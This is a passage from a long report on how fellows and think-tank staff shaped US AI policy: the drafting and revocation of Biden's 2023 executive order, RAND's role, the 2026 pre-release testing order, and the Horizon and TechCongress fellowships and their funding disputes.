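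Avi Gupta was a computer science master's student whom the programme placed at OMB, the office that circulates draft orders. He was assigned to help write a policy on how agencies should manage the risks of their own AI, and he spoke to nearly every major agency in the process. When generative AI became a priority, his small team was among the few with expertise in it, and he "ended up playing a role in drafting that executive order". He attributed this to being in the right place at the right time.

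Liana Keesing and Regina Ta worked on AI policy, but not on the order. Keesing, an electrical engineering student, spent the summer with the Senate's homeland security committee, where she proposed a hearing on how the government buys AI and helped organise it. Ta wrote about generative AI in schools for the Brookings Institution.

The claim that "the first cohort helped" refers to one fellow in nine, Gupta, who described his own role in his programme's publicity. His account is believable because junior people usually influence an order by helping its drafters. If it is accurate, his time to role was a few weeks, much the shortest so far, and he had almost no prior experience. The placements lasted ten weeks, according to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*, and a summer placement would normally have ended about two months before the signing. He was therefore probably there for early text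 but not for the final bargaining.

The programme's second cohort, in 2024, had 12 fellows. One of them, Allison Jia, worked for the same Senate committee on a bill about government purchases of AI that had grown partly out of Keesing's hearing. She said her colleagues changed definitions in the bill when she brought them evidence. Like Gupta, she joined a small team that already had a text to write and lacked technical people.

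### RAND's part in the order

RAND has a stronger claim than Stanford. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny, who had been running RAND for more than a year, told staff that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes the remark.

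In December, Politico reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), set out both accounts and demanded a list of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order. Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND assisted with the drafting, which goes further than the words the Examiner quotes.

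The description of the scientist fits Jeff Alstott, who told the Senate his title was senior information scientist. He had managed AI research programmes at IARPA, then worked in the White House science office and at the NSC, where he too was a director for technology and national security. If Politico meant him, the White House got its draft language from someone who had recently held the same job as the people who requested it.

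Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Five of them can be compared with what the government did.

| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | The order and its follow-up |
|---|---|
| Owners report computing clusters of, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips, and check customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second; cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models |
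| Developers must secure models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers report how they secure such models, with the same threshold |
| Independent assessors review the largest models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report their own test results |
| Companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers | Recipients of federal funding must buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework |
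| The same companies screen orders for dangerous sequences | Covered by the same framework |

The remaining proposal was a safe harbour in which companies and government could share safety problems. The reporting duty applied only to companies, which had to report to the Commerce Department.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the most striking match, but it doesn't show who took it from whom. The White House had been at work for months when Alstott testified, and he may have known the figure was already in a draft. The most demanding proposal, independent review that could delay a release, didn't make it into the order. Matheny's testimony that March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), was looser. He suggested tracking the hardware used for AI, considering a regulatory framework and bringing in private experts on short appointments.

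Critics object mainly to RAND's money and connections. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in the month of the order, to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's governing trust, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct RAND scientist, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz argued that section 4 would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies, and he tied it to what he called a censorship campaign by the administration. Others suspected the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and many of whose members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of that criticism came from inside RAND, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

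The argument that the order protected incumbents doesn't fit the reporting duty well, because the duty fell on the few companies able to train at 10²⁶ operations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and spared smaller ones. Compulsory review before release would have been a much higher barrier to newcomers, but RAND's proposal for it failed. The objection about disclosure is stronger. RAND, whose president helps oversee an AI developer, gave the White House draft rules for AI developers, and the public learned of it from a reporter after the signing.

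### What the revocation undid

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with many other Biden orders. Three days later he signed a replacement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's order dangerous and its requirements for companies "unnecessarily burdensome".

Revoking an order ends its instructions but doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have already done under it. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, an alert from the law firm Wiley two days after the revocation, treated what would happen to that work as the open question. The replacement order required Trump's advisers to review every policy and regulation agencies had produced under the old one (Federal Register, 2025).

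By then there was a lot to review. The White House had said in October 2024 that agencies had finished every first-year task on schedule (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024, *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order*). This was the administration's assessment of its own work, and many of the tasks were reports. Some were more substantial, such as the rule on suppliers of synthetic DNA, which the White House (2024) expected to take effect in 2025.

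The duty to report large models, the only part of the order that put a direct legal obligation on AI developers, lost its basis. More of the structure inside agencies survived. In April 2025 OMB replaced Biden's two memos on how agencies buy and use AI and reduced his several levels of risk to a single "high-impact" category, according to ML Strategies (2025). But Brookings found that the new memos kept the position of chief AI officer, which at least 57 agencies had filled by July 2024, and gave any agency without one 60 days to name one. The memos also kept the officers' council, the agencies' AI governance boards and their public lists of AI uses.

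Gupta's original assignment, the policy on agencies' own AI, probably contributed to the first of those Biden memos. If so, the routine guidance he was hired to work on has had a more lasting effect than the order he was proud to have helped draft.

Two other projects from Biden's term continued. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot scheme in 2024 to give researchers computing power and data. The US AI Safety Institute is now called CAISI, and the new administration changed its remit. The House Science Committee (2026) mentions both in its briefing for a January hearing on Trump's AI plans.

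The order's computing threshold has spread further than its other parts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### The return of testing in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration considered government oversight of new AI models, an idea it had previously dismissed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software by itself, and officials worried about the consequences. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines. The administration also considered requiring companies to share models before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that industry and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas.

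Trump's 2 June order asks companies to give the government access to certain advanced models for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Companies may decline, and the order, as quoted by NOTUS, rules out any reading that would create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House insisted it was not overseeing all new models, Fortune (2026) reported.

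The 2026 order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it gives government testers the model itself and not only the company's account of its tests. But it is voluntary, covers only cyber risks, and leaves out CAISI. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former adviser in the White House science office, warned in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* that companies might not know which agency to deal with.

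Companies had meanwhile continued to show their models to the government. CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). Biden's order only partly explains this. The leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House before he signed it, and they had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the next administration.

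### Whether fifteen months counts

The order was in force for just under 15 months. On one view, working on it still counts as influence by any ordinary standard. Dozens of agencies changed what they did, chief AI officers are still in post, and a state law uses the order's threshold. Buchanan coordinated a policy that the president signed and agencies carried out, and a later president's decision doesn't change that. This view is right for measuring time to role, which depends on when someone reached the work and would be meaningless if a change of government could erase it.

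On the other view, the people who worked on the order failed at the part they cared about most. Section 4 was meant to give the government a lasting legal right to know what the largest developers were building, but it lapsed before many models had crossed the threshold. Most of what survived was routine administration that any government using AI would need. Testing before release returned in 2026 because of a new model's hacking ability, and an administration that had denounced the 2023 order designed the scheme. Someone deciding whether to spend four years on such work should give this view more weight, at least for anything that depends on a president's signature alone.

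In April 2024, two of RAND's own researchers warned in a paper on generative AI and misinformation that a new president could overturn the order, and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent.

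## The Horizon fellows of 2022 to 2024

An AI law that can outlast a president has to come from Congress, where few offices employ anyone who knows the technology well. Remco Zwetsloot had seen the same shortage at CSET, where he was on the launch team and helped with hiring from 2019. Applicants with strong technical knowledge but no policy experience seemed risky to hire, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, he called this a real loss and said he had found very few programmes to send the technical people to.

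So Zwetsloot started one. He had never run a non-profit and did not yet have an organization to house it, so Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to do so as a trial. The first cohort began work in 2022 in the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, and *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* invited applications for a second cohort under the same name. By late 2023 the Horizon Institute for Public Service was a separate non-profit about a year old, and Zwetsloot spoke of the 2022 fellows as Horizon fellows.

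### From application to placement

Horizon picks its fellows in the autumn, using written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a Binghamton University careers-office copy of the call for the 2027 cohort, lists these steps. Applicants need to know their technology but don't need policy experience. Training runs from January to March, part-time and mostly online, so people can keep their jobs. For most of the first cohort it took eight weeks at about seven hours a week, plus a weekend in Washington. By 2023 it had grown to roughly ten weeks. Fellows learn how Congress and the agencies work, practise writing for policymakers, and hear from people who have spent years in the field.

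The second phase, matching, probably matters more than the fifty or sixty hours of study, which are too few to turn an engineer into a congressional aide. Horizon introduces fellows to offices that want technical help, comments on their applications and coaches them for interviews. Fellows choose where to apply, and the offices decide whom to take. In 2022 Open Philanthropy allowed two months for finding a think tank or agency and three weeks for finding a congressional office. Fellows who found nothing had to leave the programme, but Open Philanthropy expected few to fail because similar schemes had more interested offices than fellows.

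In the third phase the fellow works full-time at the host office for a year, or for six months as a junior fellow, and can renew for a second term. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency. Junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, can go only to think tanks, so the fastest route into government is closed to them.

The host office directs a fellow's work, and Horizon pays the salary. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that fellows in government serve under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The government reimbursed Ben Buchanan's salary under the same law, but it does not do so for Horizon's fellows. A manager can watch a fellow work for a year before offering a permanent job, which removes most of the hiring risk that Zwetsloot had seen at CSET.

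### Pay and funding

Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 cohort of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow. The total includes grants to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme.

Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the Washington Examiner reported. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave about 39% of that. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for individual donors, so the filings don't show who gave nearly half of the total. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of sources to last. It now has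 more sources, but outsiders can't tell how much it still depends on Moskovitz.

Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay well below what technology companies offer because he didn't want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The 2027 cohort will get $130,000, or $78,000 for juniors, and a new senior grade for people with about 12 or more years of experience starts at $190,000. Horizon has also opened a "rapid response" fellowship that places experienced professionals in agencies as quickly as possible. Both additions depart somewhat from its original purpose of giving policy newcomers a first job.

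### The 2022 cohort

Ten of the first 15 fellows specialised in AI and five in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy published their names, host offices and earlier careers.

| Host office | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 |

Only three of the ten AI fellows therefore began in government. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for Nvidia helping the Energy Department use its supercomputers, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where his work included the Senate's AI caucus. Julia Pan, who had advised start-ups on selling to the government, went to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Lisa Einstein went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect federal networks and essential services from attack.

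Several others had more policy experience than the programme's purpose suggests. At least five of the 15 had already held posts in federal agencies or done contract work for them. Joseph Keller had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation and then a senior director of government relations at the American Psychological Association. Krystal Jackson returned to CSET, where she had been a fellow, and Di Cooke had held a research fellowship at GovAI. Jackson and Cooke had probably entered AI policy before Open Philanthropy chose them, so measuring their time to role from 2022 would understate it.

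Einstein rose fastest of those whose later jobs are on record. She had just finished two master's degrees at Stanford, and had earlier taught physics in Guinea for the Peace Corps and danced professionally. In 2022 she became executive director of CISA's advisory committee on cybersecurity. In 2023 she became CISA's senior adviser for AI and, according to Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein*, led the development of its AI Roadmap, a plan for using AI in cyber defence and for protecting AI systems and infrastructure. In August 2024 CISA made her its first chief AI officer.

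Whether she held a shaping role depends on how strictly one reads the definition, since a roadmap is not an order, a rule, an institute or a law. FedScoop's *CISA names Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer* reported that she also had "a central role" in a trial of AI for detecting software vulnerabilities. That trial resembles a task that Executive Order 14110 gave her department, so she was probably carrying out the order rather than writing it. Still, an agency's own plan can change what its staff do more than a line in an executive order does, so excluding her on a strict reading seems a little harsh.

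She resigned in February 2025, a month after the change of administration, according to Nextgov's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). By May 2026, CISA had lost about a third of the staff it had at the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

### What Horizon claims for its alumni

The later cohorts were larger. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, counted more than 50 placed fellows. In July 2025 Horizon told applicants that they would join more than 85 current and former fellows. If that figure includes the 2025 cohort, about 70 people entered in the three years after the first cohort, or about 23 a year. By July 2026 Horizon was advertising more than 100. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, an earlier call for applications, listed the White House and the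 Departments of Defense and Commerce among the placements.

Horizon made two claims about what its alumni went on to do in its July 2025 call for applications, which survives on a job board as Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Near the top, it said that more than 90% had moved into "full-time roles in policy and government". Further down, it said that 100% had gone on to policy and public service jobs "or to graduate programs". The two claims can both be true if all the remaining alumni went to graduate school. If there were 60 alumni, that would be at most five people.

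The 90% figure is the more useful of the two, since it leaves out the students. But "policy" covers think tanks as well as government, so a fellow who stays on at a think tank, where most of the 2022 cohort began, counts the same as one hired by a Senate committee. Horizon doesn't say how long anyone stayed. Einstein counts as a success by this measure, although she had left CISA five months before the call came out. The call still listed CISA among the places where alumni had gone on to work. Because the figure measures first jobs, it reflects the government job losses of 2025 only through fellows who were finishing that year.

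Horizon also advertised a 100% placement rate in 2025. Under the 2022 rules, people became fellows only once they had found a host office, so a rate calculated over "fellows" would have been 100% by definition. Later calls use the word for everyone selected, which makes the figure more informative. In 2026 Binghamton University passed on a slightly weaker claim of a "nearly 100%" matching rate, and the claim that every alumnus had gone on to policy work or graduate school no longer appeared. Probably at least one person had failed to match and at least one had gone on to do something else. But if the figure of over 90% is right, very few alumni went straight back to industry or research.

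A high rate of staying might owe more to selection than to the fellowship, because Horizon looks for people who want to stay in public service. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but it judged that it was too early to say what the programme does for careers. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) found that fellowships in general raise later government employment, but this result concerns a wider set of programmes.

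### Documented conversions

There is little public record of fellowships turning into full-time jobs. In the clearest case, an aide told Politico that the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its Horizon AI fellow full-time by October 2023. The fellow had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing and funds research, including some on AI. The law passed before most of the cohort could have done much work on it, so the fellow presumably worked on carrying it out.

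Two more examples come from Horizon's profiles of its fellows, which the Washington Examiner examined in 2025. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security and researched whether export controls could reduce risks at the intersection of AI and biology. Both received offers to continue in government, though the offers alone don't show that they stayed. Neither account links its fellow to the text of a particular rule or bill.

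Zwetsloot's example of a success from the first year was a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services who helped run the government's program for free Covid tests and masks, which was unrelated to AI. The fellow worked in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip rules, to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, the offices of Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China and the gaps in the export rules that it was allegedly exploiting. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office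 whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer.

Nobody has published a description of what the fellow did, and the Washington Examiner's account doesn't make clear whether the fellow was still in the office when Banks's staff drafted the bill. Under the definitions used here, the fellow did not hold a shaping role, because even an advising role must be documented. The evidence for Saif Khan's part in the chip controls also comes largely from press interviews, but in his case former officials described what he did.

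Banks's fellow had technical training and worked in a small office, but that does not show that the fellow worked on the chip bill. The fellow may have drafted the whole bill or may have spent the year on something else. In an earlier case from October 2023, Politico counted Senator Todd Young, one of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, among the senators with a Horizon fellow. Young's spokesperson replied that the fellow was a biosecurity specialist with "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The bill also would not have needed a Horizon fellow to exist, since both parties had backed tighter chip controls for years.

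The Senate put the proposal into its version of the annual defence bill, but the final act, which became law in December 2025, left it out.

### The dispute over donor-funded fellows

By the autumn of 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Heinrich, Young and Mike Rounds, the three senators closest to Schumer on AI. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the first cohort, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

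Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that this was a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has particular policy interests, or draft bills or brief legislators on subjects where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the milder request for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC might use to place foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

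Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that donors were directing anyone. Zwetsloot said the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, steer fellows to particular offices or screen them for belief in long-term AI risks. Horizon's policy was to refuse donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the programme. He called the idea of a financial motive misguided, and Moskovitz said that returns on his Anthropic investment would go to his philanthropic work. But Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total.

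The denial about screening fits the later programme better than the early one. The call for the first cohort sought people with an interest in, or expertise relevant to, the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, while recruiting the second cohort, said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that they did not need any particular worldview. Zwetsloot's statement may be literally accurate, since people can be interested in a risk without believing it is likely. The wording would still have drawn in applicants who already worried about such risks, and Horizon later dropped it from its website.

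Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the AAAS also fund fellows in Congress. The comparison is fair, and Stretton's rule would cause trouble for those schemes too, depending on who pays for them. But the two organizations are not fully independent of Horizon, which has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

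Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023. She worried that the fellows would focus Congress on human extinction and distract it from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also argued that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few others could comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then move on, making a mistaken emphasis hard to correct. He also objected that little of the funding was visible to lawmakers. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones, a claim that many experts dispute. Congress never adopted the Blumenthal and Hawley plan, so neither prediction about licensing has been tested.

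Host offices mostly replied that fellows work under supervision. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policy and that senior aides oversaw his fellow. The House Science Committee said much the same. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond. Supervision is a weak answer, because almost every congressional aide who drafts a bill is supervised and still gets to choose the first wording.

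The critics also had little evidence. Politico reported that Horizon fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, but it did not identify any clause that a fellow had written. It cited an Open Philanthropy web page that described the job rather than any fellow's actual work, and photographs of at least two fellows at the September forum.

The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in 2025 and repeated Stretton's criticism, but it focused mainly on effective altruism, and its examples were about keeping chips from China. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and also found placements at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations entirely determine the fellows' work. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls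 and of effective altruism, and that a few had published essays against effective altruism's apocalyptic arguments.

These two attacks are hard to reconcile. In 2023 the charge was that Horizon's fellows would write rules to suit OpenAI and Anthropic, but the 2025 examples involve restrictions on Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. Anthropic supports the chip controls, so a conflict of interest is possible in its case. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that American firms do not lack access to advanced chips, which weakens the case for the GAIN AI Act.

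Critics and supporters disagree most plainly about fellows who take regular government jobs. Zwetsloot has said he hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary because government has its own technical staff. A fellow who takes a regular government job is also no longer paid by a donor. The Washington Examiner treats the same job offers as the way Horizon's influence persists after the fellowship ends. Stretton's objection is about who pays fellows, so it stopped applying to the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow once that fellow was hired.

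## TechCongress fellows and AI legislation

Travis Moore suggested a remedy for part of this dispute two years before it began. Moore founded TechCongress, a non-profit that has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. In his *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), he asked the House to keep a public register of every externally funded fellow, listing the original source of the money, any intermediary, the amount and the office where the fellow worked. He also wanted the ethics rules for former staff to cover former fellows, so that they could not lobby their old office for a year. A register would have met David Skaggs's request for disclosure, but not Tim Stretton's objection to the funding itself.

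### How the programme works

Moore was legislative director to Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, when the House voted in 2013 on a bill about sharing cyber threat information. He needed to know what it would mean for companies to anonymise personal data, but he could find nobody on the congressional staff to explain it, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. In 2021 he estimated that fewer than 20 of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology.

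Raising the money took most of 2015. Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by one of the programme's funders, describes a crowdfunding campaign that raised only about $8,000 but led to a profile in the Washington Post. The profile helped Moore reach foundations and find a temporary home at the think tank New America.

Mid-career fellows serve for twelve months and early-career fellows for ten. They spend three weeks learning how Congress works, including how to write a memo and plan a hearing, and then interview with offices that want a fellow. In the year before Moore testified, 865 people applied, and TechCongress was placing about 16 a year. Many fellows arrive without any government experience, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Aleena Khan, 2026), and the programme now also counts journalists,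 geneticists and economists as technologists.

TechCongress limits its donors more strictly than Horizon does. It takes no money from companies and caps each funder's share of its budget. It has advertised that cap as 20%, but its *About Us* page now gives 25%. Good Ventures' 39% share of Horizon's grants would exceed either limit.

The programme also promises to serve both parties equally. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2024), seven of the 13 fellows in the January 2024 cohort went to Democrats and four to Republicans. The other two joined House committees, where each party has its own staff, so the split may have been as close as seven to six.

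### How many fellows became staff

The rosters, including TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, list 7 placements in 2018, 10 in 2019, 16 in both 2020 and 2021, 20 in both 2022 and 2023, and 13 in 2024. These include early-career "scholars" and four people on a one-off pandemic programme that helped Congress work digitally. With the small 2016 and 2017 cohorts and the 14 fellows of 2025, the total is 122, one fewer than TechCongress announced in June 2025.

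TechCongress placed 102 people between 2018 and 2024, but far fewer count as early entrants to AI policy, because many worked mainly on other subjects. Only six of the 13 fellows in the January 2024 cohort had AI in their published portfolios. The others had subjects such as health privacy, cybersecurity and small-business contracts.

TechCongress said that 30 of its 123 fellows had become full-time congressional staff by June 2025. Fourteen of the 123 were still in their fellowships, so the share among those who had finished was about 28%. In December, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* gave the number as 35 out of 130, and a 2026 TechCongress job advertisement, *Vice President of Expansion*, gave it as 31 out of 146. These numbers can't all be right, because the total number of fellows ever hired can't fall, but the share is between a fifth and a bit over a quarter. TechCongress also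 says that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, which includes federal agencies.

In 2025, five of the 14 fellows got staff jobs, the best result in recent years. Four stayed with their host offices. The fifth, Connor Sandagata, moved from Senator Mike Rounds's office to Senator Cynthia Lummis's to cover AI and export controls. Lummis's office had hosted a TechCongress fellow in most years since 2021.

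At first Moore expected technologists to spend a year in Congress and go back to industry. He changed his mind after seeing how long they took to become useful. He said a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year will produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. By that arithmetic, one person who stays four years produces as much as 40 people who each stay for one. Nobody measured this, and the tripling is surely a figure of speech, but the general point that staying longer matters fits the fact that bills often take several Congresses to pass.

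In 2023 Moore counted just under 30 technologists on congressional staff and wanted about 60 by 2026. TechCongress alumni alone could not have closed that gap, because at most 35 had taken staff jobs by the end of 2025, and some of those had already left.

### Four fellows

Anna Lenhart has the best-documented career of the fellows. She led an AI ethics initiative in IBM's federal consulting business before TechCongress placed her with the House antitrust subcommittee in 2020. TechCongress' *All eyes on Rosenworcel's first public commission meeting* reproduces a Politico notice that she had joined the staff of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, in 2021. She was still working in Congress in January 2023. By that August she was a policy fellow at George Washington University, and she later became a senior adviser in the White House science office. The Federation of American Scientists'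 *Anna Lenhart* now describes her as an independent scholar and doctoral candidate. Her IBM job may count as AI policy work, so the date she entered the field is debatable.

Joel Burke moved from an AI start-up to the office of August Pfluger, a Texas Republican in the House, in January 2022. He then worked for Schumer's ally Rounds. In an essay for TechCongress, Burke says his start-up experience shaped how Rounds's office approached AI legislation. He worked on several amendments to the annual defence bill and on the AI Insight Forums, the closed meetings that Schumer held with executives, researchers and campaigners in the autumn of 2023. He was at the centre of the Senate's AI work within two years of joining Pfluger. He also held a shaping role if any of the amendments became law, but he does not identify them.

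Crystal Grant, who has a doctorate in genetics, joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in the summer of 2020. She worked on three bills, none of which was introduced. She had expected this because Democrats were in the minority, and had chosen an office known for investigations. By her account, her research into the statistics of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led the agency to correct a figure that misstated the risk of Covid death for people of colour. She also says her work on racial bias in clinical algorithms prompted the first federal inquiry into the subject. She is now a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, where she studies how AI affects biosecurity.

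In January 2024, Lars Schönander left the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, for the Senate's small business committee, where he traced the foreign ties of companies in a federal research programme. He then returned to the think tank and was admitted to Dartmouth's business school, with plans to work in manufacturing. His fellowship was mostly about procurement, so he isn't an early entrant in the sense used here, but many TechCongress fellows have careers like his.

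### The Altman hearing and the antitrust report

TechCongress lists the hearing with OpenAI's Sam Altman among its fellows' achievements. According to Burke's essay, a congressional aide preparing for a hearing writes a memo on the subject, researches the witnesses, drafts questions and explains how the hearing fits the member's wider plans. On some committees, fellows also help choose the witnesses, which gives them more influence than drafting questions does.

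On 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI, which drew enormous coverage. Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus, according to the transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023). Four months later, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a licensing plan for AI, which did not succeed. When Altman next testified, on 8 May 2025, the subject was how to outmanoeuvre China, and he stressed the need to stay ahead, Goldman (2025) reported.

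TechCongress names no fellow in connection with the 2023 hearing, so the hearing can't count towards anyone's time to role. Moore makes the broader claim that technologists on the staff made hearings better and more frequent. He contrasts the questioning of Facebook's chief executive in 2018 with the more thoughtful exchanges at the Altman hearing. He adds that the Judiciary Committee held four technology hearings in the two years before the Facebook one, but had already held eleven in the Congress that began in January 2023. However, the release of ChatGPT would have led to more hearings anyway, and Altman was an easier witness because he had come to ask for regulation.

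The claim about the House antitrust report is much better supported, because Lenhart has described her part in it and Politico's notice confirms where she worked. The subcommittee investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google for 16 months and published its report in October 2020. Lenhart had expected to spend her fellowship on automated decisions and people's rights over their data. She told a podcast, in a passage TechCongress reproduces, that much of the conduct the antitrust team was studying happened through automated systems, such as those Amazon uses to place its own products. Her technical background was therefore useful in an investigation that was not formally about AI.

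The report led to a package of bills in 2021. Congress passed some minor ones, including one that raised filing fees for the largest mergers, but rejected or ignored the rest. In *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, Lenhart (2024) recalled the "incredible amount of advocacy" behind the failed competition and privacy bills.

### The AI bills that passed and those that stalled

Congress passed several AI laws between 2019 and 2025, most of them modest. The table lists the main ones alongside some of the best-known proposals that failed.

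| Bill | What it does or would have done | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act | Requires guidance on agencies' own use of AI | Law in December 2020, inside a spending act |
| National AI Initiative Act | Coordinates federal AI research | Law in January 2021, inside the defence act |
| AI Training Act | Teaches federal buyers about AI | Law in October 2022 |
| Advancing American AI Act | Makes agencies list their uses of AI | Law in December 2022, inside the defence act |
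| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Makes platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Law in May 2025 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Would make companies assess their automated decisions | Introduced repeatedly since 2019, never passed |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Would have set national privacy rules | Approved by a House committee in 2022, no floor vote |
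| AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act | Would have made companies assess the impact of risky AI | Approved by a Senate committee in 2024, no floor vote |
| CREATE AI Act | Would have given researchers shared computing power | Approved by a Senate committee in 2024, no floor vote |

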